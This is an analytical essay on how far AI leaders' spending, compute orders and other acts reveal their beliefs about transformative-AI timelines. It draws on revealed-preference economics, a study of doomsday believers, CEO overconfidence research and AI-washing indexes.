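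Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 80 per cent if he recovered and 40 per cent if he did not. These average to the known 50 per cent chance that he had the drug only if she gives him a 25 per cent chance of recovering in the trial. If he recovers, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he had the placebo, so the chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 20 per cent of 25 per cent, or 5 per cent. Since he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the placebo, she thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering without the drug. Her indifference to the insurance suggested 90 per cent only because money would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered.

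The head of an AI company would have to agree to this procedure, but it suggests looking for acts that pay off before transformative AI arrives, while money still has its ordinary value. One example is a bet on what next year's models will be able to do. Such a bet would show what a leader expects next year, but not when they expect transformative AI.

AI leaders also differ from ordinary gamblers in that they can affect the result. Baccelli writes that a bettor tries to benefit from the way the world goes, not to change it. A leader who builds a data centre does both. He may think transformative AI is likely by 2030 only if somebody pays for it, in which case his spending is partly an attempt to make his forecast come true.

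### The case for asking people directly

Manski concluded that economists cannot understand decisions under uncertainty from choices alone, and should also ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. He looked for the scientific basis of his profession's distrust of such questions and found very little. One source was a 1946 attack on interviews with businessmen. Another was a set of studies from the 1950s and early 1960s in which people's verbal predictions about their household finances were little help in predicting what they bought.

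Those studies used vague questions. People disagree about what "fairly likely" means, but 30 per cent means the same thing to everyone. Percentages also let an observer check whether a person's answers are consistent. For example, a leader who gives AGI a 30 per cent chance by 2028 cannot sensibly give it 20 per cent by 2030. In 1966, the economist F. Thomas Juster found that consumers' stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than a plain yes or no did. Manski found in his surveys that people willingly answer such questions and use the whole scale from 0 to 100, usually rounding to the nearest 5.

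Economists now largely accept this view. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (Manski, 2017) reports that their reluctance has faded and that substantial data now exist. Some researchers also combine what people say with what they do. For example, *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Meango, Henry and Mourifie, 2025) uses people's stated choices to correct for hidden differences between them when estimating demand from their actual choices.

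Most of this research assumes that people answer honestly. That is reasonable for a family that might buy a car, but much less so for a chief executive whose investors and regulators are listening. A stated probability is still useful, because an observer can compare it with the probability that the leader's spending would require. Amodei has given a rare example, a 90 per cent chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years.

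### The least a person must believe

In simple cases, the probability required to justify an act is easy to work out. Suppose a person gives up C to do something that brings a benefit B if transformative AI arrives within a certain period, and nothing otherwise. If the person thinks the probability of arrival is p, the expected benefit is p × B. The act is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/B.

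If C is 1 and B is 10, the person will act on any probability above 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 11 per cent will do the same thing as someone who is 95 per cent sure. The act shows only that p is above 10 per cent, so the person may still think that transformative AI will probably not arrive in the period.

A refusal can set an upper limit. If the same person turns down another act that costs 4 and brings the same benefit of 10, then p must be below 40 per cent. The two decisions together place p between 10 and 40 per cent, provided the observer has the right figures for costs and benefits. For example, if money were worth half as much after transformative AI, the benefit of the cheaper act would fall to 5 and its threshold would rise to 20 per cent.

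Many acts also bring some return even if transformative AI does not arrive. A data centre, for example, can serve ordinary customers. If they would cover 0.8 of its cost, only 0.2 is at risk, and the threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If they would cover the whole cost, the leader should build it whatever he thinks about transformative AI. Orders for computing power need a fuller model, because a company must choose how much to buy and can go bankrupt if it buys too much.

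The threshold also applies to a particular period, so a person's choice may not show what date they would name. The two forecasters who answered "2030" put the chance of arrival within two years at 29 and 2 per cent. If an act benefits a person only when AI arrives within two years, and its threshold is 10 per cent, only the first forecaster will do it, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the two would name different dates.

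### How much an act should change an observer's mind

The threshold rule assumes that people calculate perfectly and that their payoffs are known. A less strict approach compares how often people who expect transformative AI soon would make a given choice with how often other people would. The first figure divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 leaders expect transformative AI soon, and that 90 per cent of these believers would build a large data centre, compared with 60 per cent of the other leaders. Then 36 believers and 36 non-believers would build one. Learning that a leader has built a large data centre would therefore raise the probability that he is a believer from 40 per cent to only 50 per cent.

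Now suppose that 30 per cent of believers, but only 3 per cent of the others, would sell a healthy business at a loss to concentrate on AI. Of the 100 leaders, 12 believers and about 2 others would sell, so the probability that a leader who sells is a believer rises to about 87 per cent, even though most believers would not sell.

| Act (invented numbers) | Chance if the leader expects AI soon | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes, if the leader does it | 40% becomes, if not |
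|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a data centre | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 50% | 14% |
| Sells a healthy business at a loss | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 87% | 32% |

The same calculation works for any starting probability once it is converted to odds. A probability of 40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying by 10 gives 20 to 3, or 87 per cent. But for AI leaders, the chances used in the calculation are guesses. It helps to look at companies whose leaders openly doubt that transformative AI is near. If they are building data centres too, the chance that a leader would build them without believing it is near cannot be low.

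Observers can easily count one decision several times. A company that decides to build a data centre will also sign a power contract, order chips and borrow money. If an observer treats these as four separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability that the company's leaders believe their timelines rises from 40 per cent to 77 per cent. But almost anyone who builds a data centre has to do the other three things, whatever they believe, so the four acts together should raise the probability only to about 50 per cent, as one act would. An additional act counts only to the extent that, among leaders who have already done the first, believers are more likely to do it than non-believers.

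Spending increases at two companies are not independent signs of what their leaders believe if one company raised its spending because the other did. The same is true if investors are rewarding every company that spends on AI.

### Six questions to ask about any behaviour

In practice an observer seldom has good numbers, but these questions help to show whether an act is strong or weak evidence.

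1. **Would someone with long timelines do it too?** If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however expensive or dramatic the act is.
2. **Who bears the cost?** A chief executive usually spends shareholders' money. If he would bear a twentieth of the cost and receive a tenth of the benefit, his own threshold is half the company's.
3. **Could the person have done otherwise?** A leader may be carrying out a contract that a predecessor signed, or may have been unable to buy more chips at any price.
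4. **Can the person reverse it?** A company that can resell its chips or sublet its buildings risks only the part of the cost that it could not recover.
5. **Over what period does it pay?** An investment that pays for itself in two years says almost nothing about what its buyer expects in ten. One that pays only after twenty years of ordinary business is evidence against short timelines.
6. **Does it respond to the median or to a small chance of an extreme outcome?** People insure their houses without expecting a fire. A leader might similarly prepare for transformative AI by 2028 while thinking it will probably come much later.

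A chief executive reveals little about her beliefs on AI timelines when her company rents servers for three years and can sublet them. Companies that expect nothing unusual from AI rent servers too, the shareholders pay, and the company can recover much of the money. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 might be fair, which would raise an observer's confidence that she believes her stated timeline from 40 per cent to 42 per cent. She would reveal far more by putting most of her own savings into something that will be worthless unless transformative AI arrives by 2030. Even then, she might be betting on a small chance of an enormous gain, so an observer would have to look at the odds she accepted.

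### Why inaction is usually weak evidence

The things AI leaders have not done are usually weak evidence that they don't believe their timelines. Critics often argue that leaders who really expected transformative AI in two years would sell their houses, stop hiring or put every dollar into chips. But in the table above, only 30 per cent of believers would sell a healthy business at a loss, so learning that a leader has kept one only slightly lowers the probability that they are a believer. Critics can also think of dozens of dramatic things a believer might do, and any actual believer will have left most of them undone.

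Inaction often has explanations other than disbelief. The leader may have been unable to act, as when Amodei says he could not buy $10 trillion of compute for the middle of 2027. He may have acted privately. Or he may think acting would not help, since someone who expects money to lose most of its value has little reason to rearrange his savings.

Inaction is stronger evidence of disbelief if nearly every believer would have acted. In the table, the probability that a leader believes in short timelines falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent if the leader does not build a data centre, because only one believer in ten would fail to build. To use this argument, a critic has to show that the missing act was easy, visible and clearly worthwhile for someone with short timelines.

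### Whose belief does a company's act show?

Most of the available evidence is about companies, and a company doesn't have a single set of beliefs as a person does. Economists had the same problem when they studied households. Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain that traditional models treated a household as one consumer, but these models often didn't match the data. So researchers turned to models in which household members have different preferences and bargain with each other.

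A company's choices may not reflect its leader's beliefs, because other people also have to agree to them. Suppose three directors vote on a project that is worthwhile only if transformative AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. The chief executive thinks the chance is 5 per cent, and the other two directors think it is 12 and 60 per cent. The project passes by two votes to one, and an outsider who attributes the decision to the chief executive will wrongly conclude that he thinks the chance is above 10 per cent. If a leader is sure that transformative AI is near but cannot persuade his board or his lenders, an outsider might make the opposite mistake.

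A company's decision is better evidence of its leader's belief if the leader controls the votes or pushed the decision through against opposition. Minutes, emails and testimony can show whether the leader pushed it through, but they usually become public only years later, if at all.

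## How well has inferring beliefs from behaviour worked in other fields?

Researchers have inferred beliefs most convincingly when they could design the choices people faced. They have had more trouble with chief executives, whose choices they can only observe, and even more with companies that talk about AI.

### A prophecy with a date

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011, and that everyone else would face five months of catastrophe before God destroyed creation in October. In the two weeks before 21 May, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues tested whether Camping's followers believed him (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012).

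Researchers recruited people outside Harold Camping's weekly Bible study and offered them a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks. A follower who believed his prophecy of Judgement Day would have no use for money by then. The researchers made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgement Day but do not claim to know when it will come. If Camping's followers professed the prophecy without believing it, they should have chosen much as the Adventists did.

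Each participant named the smallest payment in four weeks that they would accept instead of $5 at once. A researcher then drew one of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. If the ball showed at least the participant's figure, the participant would get the amount on the ball in four weeks, and otherwise $5 at once. Participants did best by answering honestly, because someone who would accept $10 but asked for $50 would get $5 instead of $20 if the ball showed $20.

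The typical Adventist among the 29 asked for $7. Of the 23 followers of Camping, 22 would not accept anything below $500, and the other asked for $200.

Augenblick and colleagues turned these answers into a probability. The typical Adventist valued a dollar in four weeks at about 71 cents today, so an equally patient person who was sure the world would continue would value $500 in four weeks at about $357 today. A follower who preferred $5 must have thought the chance of the world continuing was no more than 5 in 357, or 1.4 per cent. The followers therefore gave the prophecy a probability of at least 98.6 per cent, which matches the certainty that most of them expressed in the survey.

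A change in the value of money usually makes this kind of inference unreliable, but this experiment was possible because the followers agreed that money would be worthless after the date. AI leaders don't agree on what money will be worth after transformative AI, and one who expected it soon but thought money would keep its value would respond to the same offer as a sceptic would.

The experiment was small and the stakes were low. Each participant's choice had either a 6 or a 50 per cent chance of counting, so refusing the later money cost a non-believer an average of about $5 in one version and $37 in the other. The followers answered the same way in both, but some people might give up $37 out of loyalty to a group, even in private. An ethics board prevented the researchers from offering much more. About half of the people they approached declined to take part after reading the consent form.

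When the date passed, members of an online forum about the prophecy began to propose new ones. Within two hours of the predicted start, the moderator had posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the right time was midnight in Jerusalem. After that time passed, someone pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time.

Slipping dates can show that an AI leader forecasts badly, but they are poor evidence that the leader never believed the forecast. A forecaster who gives an event the same chance every year has a sound statistical reason to keep moving her date back. Camping's followers had no such reason, yet they appear to have been sincere.

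### Chief executives who kept their options

Few heads of large companies would take part in an experiment like this, so economists have looked for choices executives already make that reveal their beliefs. One involves stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at a fixed price, typically within ten years of receiving the options. She cannot sell the options, and her career already depends on the same company. A cautious executive should therefore use them once the share price is well above the fixed price, sell the shares and put the money elsewhere. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) reasoned that an executive who keeps waiting must expect the price to go on rising.

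They studied 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. Their best-known test classes a chief executive as overconfident if she ever began an option's final year still holding it, with the share price at least 40 per cent above the option's fixed price. The 40 per cent threshold comes from a model of a cautious executive who has two-thirds of her wealth in the company's stock.

Malmendier and Tate then used this measure to predict a different decision, how much a company invests. An overconfident chief executive thinks that investors undervalue her company. If she believes a share is worth $150 and investors will pay only $100, selling new shares feels like giving away $50 on each one. She will therefore invest freely when the company has plenty of cash, but hold back when she would have to sell shares to pay for a project. As this theory predicts, investment followed cash flow significantly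 more closely at companies whose chief executives had kept their options too long, and the effect was strongest at companies that depended on selling shares.

An executive might also keep an option because she knows good news that investors don't. If that were the usual reason, these executives should have gained by waiting, but on average they did not earn significantly more than they would have from the S&P 500 share index. She might instead want to postpone a tax bill or show investors her faith in the company. Those motives could explain why she waits, but not so easily why her company's investment follows its cash flow. Malmendier and Tate (2015) write in *Behavioral CEOs* that the rival explanations they examined either do not account for the measure or do not predict the same corporate behaviour.

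In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (2021), Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina checked the measure against assessments of the executives themselves. Those who had kept their stock options too long had many of the traits associated with overconfidence, but also lower general ability. Investment also followed cash flow more closely under less able chief executives. Some of what looks like optimistic belief may therefore be a lack of skill.

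The measure is also noisy. When Malmendier and Tate rebuilt it with newer data, about 40 per cent of chief executives counted as overconfident, up from about 20 per cent in the original sample. Companies were using far more options by then, so executives had more chances to keep one too long. Versions of the measure built from two databases should have matched, but their correlation was only 0.56. If each version labels 40 per cent of executives overconfident, about a quarter of those with the label in one will lack it in the other.

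Malmendier and Tate's method is more useful for judging AI leaders than their measure. They started with a benchmark for what someone without the belief would do, then tested whether the belief they had inferred predicted a separate decision. Without those steps, an AI leader's decision to keep her shares shows little about her timeline, because ordinary chief executives are often confident in their companies too.

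Executives' words can also be informative if other people can soon check them. Malmendier and Tate describe a 2014 study by the economist Otto, who measured optimism by the share of a company's voluntary earnings forecasts that turned out too high. Chief executives who scored highly also tended to keep their stock options too long. The nearest equivalent for an AI leader is a record of short-range predictions, such as Amodei's claim in 2025 about how much code AI would soon write. A long enough record could show whether he leans towards optimism, but not what he expects for 2028.

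### Comparing AI talk with AI hiring

*AI washing* means exaggerating or inventing a company's investment in AI. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, built an index to detect it at 721 US public companies between 2016 and mid-2024. Li scores what executives say and what their companies do separately:

1. For each year, a program finds the 100 terms that executives use most similarly to "AI". Terms to do with generative AI become prominent in 2023.
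2. ChatGPT reads the passages that contain these terms in executives' prepared remarks to investors. Li keeps only those that describe current, in-house AI work requiring skilled staff.
3. Each use of a term counts for more if the term is closer to "AI" in meaning. Li divides the weighted count by the length of the transcript and multiplies by 100 to get the talk score.
4. The action score comes from employees' résumés. It is the percentage of the company's jobs whose descriptions contain that year's AI terms.

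Suppose a 5,000-word transcript contains ten uses of a term with a weight of 0.8 and five uses of a term with a weight of 0.6. The weighted count is 8 + 3, or 11, so the talk score is 0.22. If 20 of the company's 4,000 jobs involve AI, its action score is 0.5.

When Li compared each company only with itself at other times, companies whose executives began to talk more about AI did not go on to employ more AI staff over the next two years. Companies that talk more about AI do tend to have more AI staff later, but mainly because large, well-funded companies have more of both. The action score predicted later AI patents, which suggests that it measures something real. The talk score did not predict an increase in patents.

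Executives had financial reasons to talk about AI anyway. In a later version of the study, Li reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI talk raised share returns by about 0.2 per cent over three days, but this gain became a loss of 1.9 per cent within a year. Executives talked far more about AI on calls held within a week of a sale of new shares, although the number of AI staff did not increase. Investors rewarded AI talk on these calls roughly seven times as strongly as at other times. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk also rose much more at companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price than at those where they had the least to gain.

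The speakers seem to have exaggerated most when they had the most to gain, as cheap-talk theory predicts. An observer should therefore give an AI leader's forecast less weight if it comes just before a fundraising round or a stock market listing.

None of this proves that a particular executive lied. Employees write their own résumés, so a fashionable job description counts as action even if the work has not changed. Lasting differences between companies, together with Li's other controls, account for 93 per cent of the variation in AI staffing, which leaves little variation for changes in talk to predict. Li's original talk score also used descriptions of current work, which need not lead to more hiring. The later version uses statements about plans instead and gives the same result. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* cautions more generally that company documents record the activity a company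 discloses, not its actual use of AI.

### A misleading 12 per cent

In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) built a similar index for about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China. Their talk score starts with how often AI terms appear in reports and investor presentations. An AI model then compares the charts with the surrounding text. If a company illustrates grand claims with generic pictures, the model gives it an exaggeration score close to 1, which nearly doubles its talk score. The action score combines patents, investment in software and data, and the pay of technical staff.

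Wen and Guo label a company as AI washing in a given quarter if its talk is in the top 30 per cent for its industry but its action over the next four quarters is in the bottom half. About 12.4 per cent of their observations meet both conditions.

That figure is mostly a product of the cut-offs. If talk and action were unrelated, half of the top 30 per cent for talk would fall in the bottom half for action, and about 15 per cent of all observations would get the label. The actual figure is lower because only about 41 per cent of the heaviest talkers are in the bottom half for action. They therefore do slightly more than the average company. This is consistent with Wen and Guo's other results, which resemble Li's. Companies that talk more also tend to act more, but a rise in one company's talk does not predict a rise in its action. At companies that had difficulty raising money, more talk even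 predicted slightly less action.

Wen and Guo's check on the companies' history is more revealing. Between 2017 and 2021, the companies with the label had also promoted blockchain and the metaverse more than their industry peers, and the researchers found no sign that they had later built businesses on either. A habit of promoting whatever technology is fashionable is better evidence of opportunism than a single gap between words and deeds. An observer could check whether an AI leader made equally dramatic forecasts about an earlier technology that he was selling at the time.

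### What an index of timelines would need

Both indexes leave out technology companies because AI is part of what those companies sell. A researcher would have to change almost every part of the method to apply it to AI leaders' timelines.

The talk score would have to record what a leader expects, by when and with what probability. Counting mentions would not work, because a leader who constantly says that AGI is decades away mentions it as often as one who says it is imminent. The action score would also have to be replaced, because nearly everyone at an AI company works on AI whatever its leader expects. A researcher would need to find acts that make sense only if transformative AI arrives early, and track them for more than a year, since a data centre can take two years to build.

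The two scores would not be on the same scale either, because an act shows only the minimum probability that a leader must believe in for the act to make sense. If he gives AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and his company's spending makes sense at any chance of 10 per cent or more, his words and his spending are consistent. Subtracting one number from the other would nevertheless suggest that he exaggerates by 50 percentage points.

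Ranking companies against each other, as Wen and Guo do, would not solve this. If every AI leader named a date three years earlier than he expected, none of them would stand out. The researcher would need an outside standard, such as Malmendier and Tate's model of a cautious executive, or a comparison group like the Adventists. The closest equivalent to the Adventists would be leaders of similar companies who expect transformative AI much later.

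An observer would also need a way to test the index. Li could check the action score against patents, but the natural check on a timeline is a leader's private forecast, which outsiders rarely see. There are also very few companies to study. Li had 20,135 quarterly observations, while six AI companies over three years would provide 72, many of them related because the companies copy each other's spending. With so little data, she will learn more by examining individual decisions than by calculating a score.

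## What does spending on computing power reveal?

AI leaders' largest decisions are about how much computing power to buy. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Leaders would be unlikely to spend so much unless they expected AI to earn a great deal of money within about five years. But a leader who expects only a large and profitable new industry might spend as much as one who expects transformative AI.

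The table gives the companies' forecasts of their capital expenditure for the whole of 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

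Some of these changes are unrelated to what leaders expect. Microsoft's forecast, for example, fell by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### Patel's charge that Anthropic buys too little

In their February 2026 interview, Patel contrasted Amodei's one-to-three-year forecast with his recent statement that Anthropic bought compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel argued that a system that could do everything a Nobel laureate can would earn trillions of dollars, so a leader who expected one soon would want the biggest data centre he could get. Caution seemed rational to Patel only for someone with longer timelines.

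Amodei answered that Anthropic has to order compute a year or two before it can use it, and that revenue might arrive later than the technology. He thought that lag could be one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would be five.

He calculated that if Anthropic's revenue, about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years from the end of 2027, a $5 trillion commitment. But if revenue turned out to be only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He added that it would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

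| What happens to revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Falls slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Grows tenfold a year, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The $800 billion case is his weakest example. A company whose revenue had grown eightyfold in two years could probably borrow the missing $200 billion, or pay to cancel part of the order. The other two cases are much stronger, because few lenders would cover a shortfall of three or nine times a company's revenue. Anthropic could try to sublet its spare capacity, but if customers everywhere were slow to adopt AI, its competitors would have spare capacity too.

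Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough computing power to profit from strong growth, but not from continued tenfold growth each year. He said its purchases were comparable to those of the biggest buyers, and he suspected that some rivals had "not written down the spreadsheet".

### Would a country of geniuses pay for itself?

Patel suggested that Amodei must mean something weaker by a "country of geniuses" than Patel did. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of human geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to use them, he argued, the geniuses could start their own companies, or work on AI research and improve the next generation of systems.

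A company that owned a "country of geniuses" could probably borrow enough to get through the diffusion lag, the year or two before revenue arrived. Amodei himself said that if such a country existed, everyone in Washington would know it, and lenders presumably would too.

However, Patel's answer assumes that the geniuses will exist by the time the bills are due. Amodei called his forecast of one to two years, or maybe one to three, "more like a 50/50 thing", so by his own estimate they quite likely won't. A leader with that much doubt about a date should not stake the company on it. Anthropic's restraint is therefore consistent both with what Amodei says he believes and with his privately expecting the geniuses in 2032.

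Amodei also asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more benefit than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

### Amodei's figures for the industry

Patel then said that even if the geniuses took three years, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei replied with rough figures for the whole industry, worked out in his head. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, that this would roughly triple every year, and that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

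| Year | Capacity the industry builds | Yearly cost at $10–15 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | 100 gigawatts | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 gigawatts | $3–4.5 trillion |

Amodei concluded that the industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", as Patel said it should. Amodei's own figures support this for 2029 but not for 2028. The figures are also projections, which are much weaker evidence of belief than a signed order.

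Spending plans for 2027 do not seem to match a threefold rise. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that the four companies and Oracle will together spend $1,090 billion in 2027, 44 per cent more than its forecast for 2026. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 is up to $1,163 billion, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026). The gap is large, though smaller builders may grow faster and dollars are an imperfect guide to gigawatts.

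Patel's best objection was that Amodei had answered for the industry when the question was about Anthropic. Patel guessed that if Anthropic's compute tripled every year, it would have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of about $100 billion a year. Amodei would not give figures for his company but said Patel's were too low. In April, according to Wachter and Wachter, Amazon disclosed that Anthropic had committed to secure up to five gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. At Amodei's prices, the full five gigawatts would cost $50 billion to $75 billion a year from one supplier. This gives his remark some support, but "up to" allows for a much smaller order, and Anthropic's prospectus is a better guide to its firm commitments.

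### Compute for research or for customers

A company also has to divide its compute between training new models and serving customers, and Patel found this division suspicious too. Anthropic had told investors that it planned to become profitable in 2028, just when a country of geniuses might make research more valuable than ever. He asked why it would not spend every spare dollar on making that country of geniuses bigger.

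Amodei answered with a hypothetical company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. The company has to choose the total in advance, but customers largely determine the split. If they want only $30 billion worth of compute, the company takes in $90 billion and loses $10 billion, but has $70 billion worth left for research. If they want $70 billion worth, its profit rises to $110 billion, but it has only $30 billion worth left for research. A profit in 2028 might therefore mean only that Anthropic had underestimated demand.

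He also argued that research has diminishing returns. Progress depends roughly on the logarithm of compute, so each doubling produces a similar improvement. Raising the research budget from $50 billion to $70 billion is about half a doubling. If the same $20 billion were spent on serving customers, they would pay $60 billion, and that revenue would help buy next year's compute.

This explains why even a company with short timelines would not put everything into research, but not why the right share should be about half. If half a doubling would bring the country of geniuses six months closer, it might be worth far more than $60 billion. A leader who believed that could free some compute by raising prices or turning customers away. Patel said it felt strange to be convincing Amodei to believe in AI progress.

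When compute is scarce, how a company divides it between training and serving customers could be quite good evidence of its leader's timeline. A company that took capacity from paying customers to finish a training run would be giving up revenue now to get a result sooner. But companies seldom publish this split, and a leader who expected ordinary progress might also shift capacity to training to catch up with a rival.

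### Why two leaders might place the same order

Amodei's fear of bankruptcy illustrates a general problem with inferring beliefs from compute orders. Suppose two leaders must order compute before they know what demand will be. Each unit costs 1 and earns 2 if customers want it, but nothing otherwise.

| Demand | Chance according to leader A | Chance according to leader B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 20% | 20% |
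| 250 units | 30% | 70% |
| 500 units (a boom) | 50% | 10% |

Leader A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a boom, while leader B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Each unit of computing power costs 1. If demand is only 100, either company will earn 200, so without savings it can afford at most 200 units. Both leaders want at least that many, because each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that customers will want the 200th unit, which means it brings in 1.6 on average. If both insist on surviving the worst case, both order exactly 200.

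An observer cannot tell from these orders which leader expects the boom. The orders show only that each leader thinks there is at least an even chance of demand for 200 units.

The result changes if a mistake costs the company less.

| Conditions | Leader A orders | Leader B orders |
|---|---|---|
| Must survive the worst case | 200 | 200 |
| Must survive, but each unit sold earns 3 | 300 | 250 |
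| Must survive, but can resell unused units for half their cost | 300 | 250 |
| Can ignore the risk of bankruptcy | Anything from 250 to 500 | 250 |

With higher margins or a resale market, leader A orders only slightly more than leader B. Even without fear of bankruptcy, A might order the same 250 units as B, because any further unit has a 50 per cent chance of earning 2, so A expects it to bring in exactly what it costs.

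Attitudes to risk can also reverse the ranking. If B, the doubter, accepts a 20 per cent chance of bankruptcy and A, the believer, does not, B orders 250 and A orders 200. If Amodei is right that some rivals have not done the calculations, their larger orders may reflect recklessness rather than shorter timelines.

Alphabet's orders for computing power are therefore more informative than Anthropic's, because Alphabet could survive a large mistake. Google's advertising business brought in $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). If Alphabet holds back, fear of bankruptcy is a less likely explanation than it would be for Anthropic.

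### What the industry's spending implies in an economic model

Wachter and Wachter try to infer what the largest companies believe from how much they invest. They use the capital expenditures of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which totaled $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts for 2026, and analysts' estimates for Microsoft, add up to $755 billion. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate.

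They assume that companies keep investing until the last dollar earns only the return that investors require. Economists call this a zero-profit condition, because that dollar earns no more than it would in an equally risky investment elsewhere. In their model, the capital that meets this condition rises in proportion to productivity, so companies that want three times as much capital must believe that AI has become three times as productive.

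The calculation has three steps:

1. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment.
2. Total investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion.
3. That total would pay for 2.7 times as much equipment. The companies would need about $1,050 billion to enlarge the stock, $155 billion to replace what wore out in the first year, and about $1,250 billion to maintain the larger stock for three more years.

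The companies' leaders must therefore believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7. If they believed it had risen less, they would expect the investment to lose money on average.

Wachter and Wachter then estimate what AI will add to the whole economy. They assume a 50 per cent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
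|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The paper's introduction puts the growth in the highest case at about 40 percentage points, which does not match the 58 in its results.

Only the 2.7-fold boom is derived from what companies spend. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 per cent probability because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and companies' spending could be exactly the same if the true chance were 5 per cent. The spending therefore supports only the moderate scenario, in which AI adds about 5 per cent to GDP over seven years. That would make AI a very successful technology, but far from another industrial revolution.

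The 2.7 also depends on several assumptions:

- The estimate for 2027 makes up 44 per cent of the four-year total, although no company had issued guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the boom would be about 2.4-fold.
- If equipment loses 15 per cent of its value each year instead of 25 per cent, the boom is about 2.2-fold.
- The model treats the investment as a response to a single jump in productivity before 2024. If some of it anticipates later booms, the jump was smaller.

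They also assume that investors require a 15 per cent return on AI capital. This assumption does not affect the 2.7 figure as long as the required return stays the same, but it does affect their estimates of AI's share of the economy.

For individual companies, this measure is only loosely connected to timelines. The implied boom is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. Oracle ranks highest largely because it started from only $5 billion of spending in 2022. Microsoft ranks above Meta, even though Nadella was dismissing AGI in 2023. He may have changed his mind since, but a company can build on this scale without a leader who talks about imminent AGI.

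Current spending is also much too small to match Amodei's description of powerful AI. Wachter and Wachter interpret his "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion, about 22 times what they expect the AI sector to produce after 2027. Reaching that output would take roughly three more booms, one more than in their singularity scenario. If large companies expected this by 2028, had the money and could get the equipment, they should be trying to build far more computing capacity.

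### Fear of falling behind

The zero-profit condition assumes that the companies respond only to the technology, but they also respond to each other. Suppose two companies share a market worth 60, and building an AI data centre costs 40. If both companies build, the market grows to 100 and they share it equally. If only one builds, that company takes the whole 100.

If its rival does not build, a company makes 60 by building and 30 by not building. If its rival does build, it makes 10 by building and nothing by not building. Each company therefore builds, regardless of what it expects the other to do, and ends up with 10 instead of the 30 it had before. Together they spend 80 to enlarge the market by 40. An observer who assumed that the total spending must pay for itself would think the companies expected the market to grow by 80, twice as much as they did expect.

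Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem and respond that their results for individual companies still imply large booms. But each company's spending may include the cost of winning customers from the others, so looking at companies separately does not remove the effect of the race.

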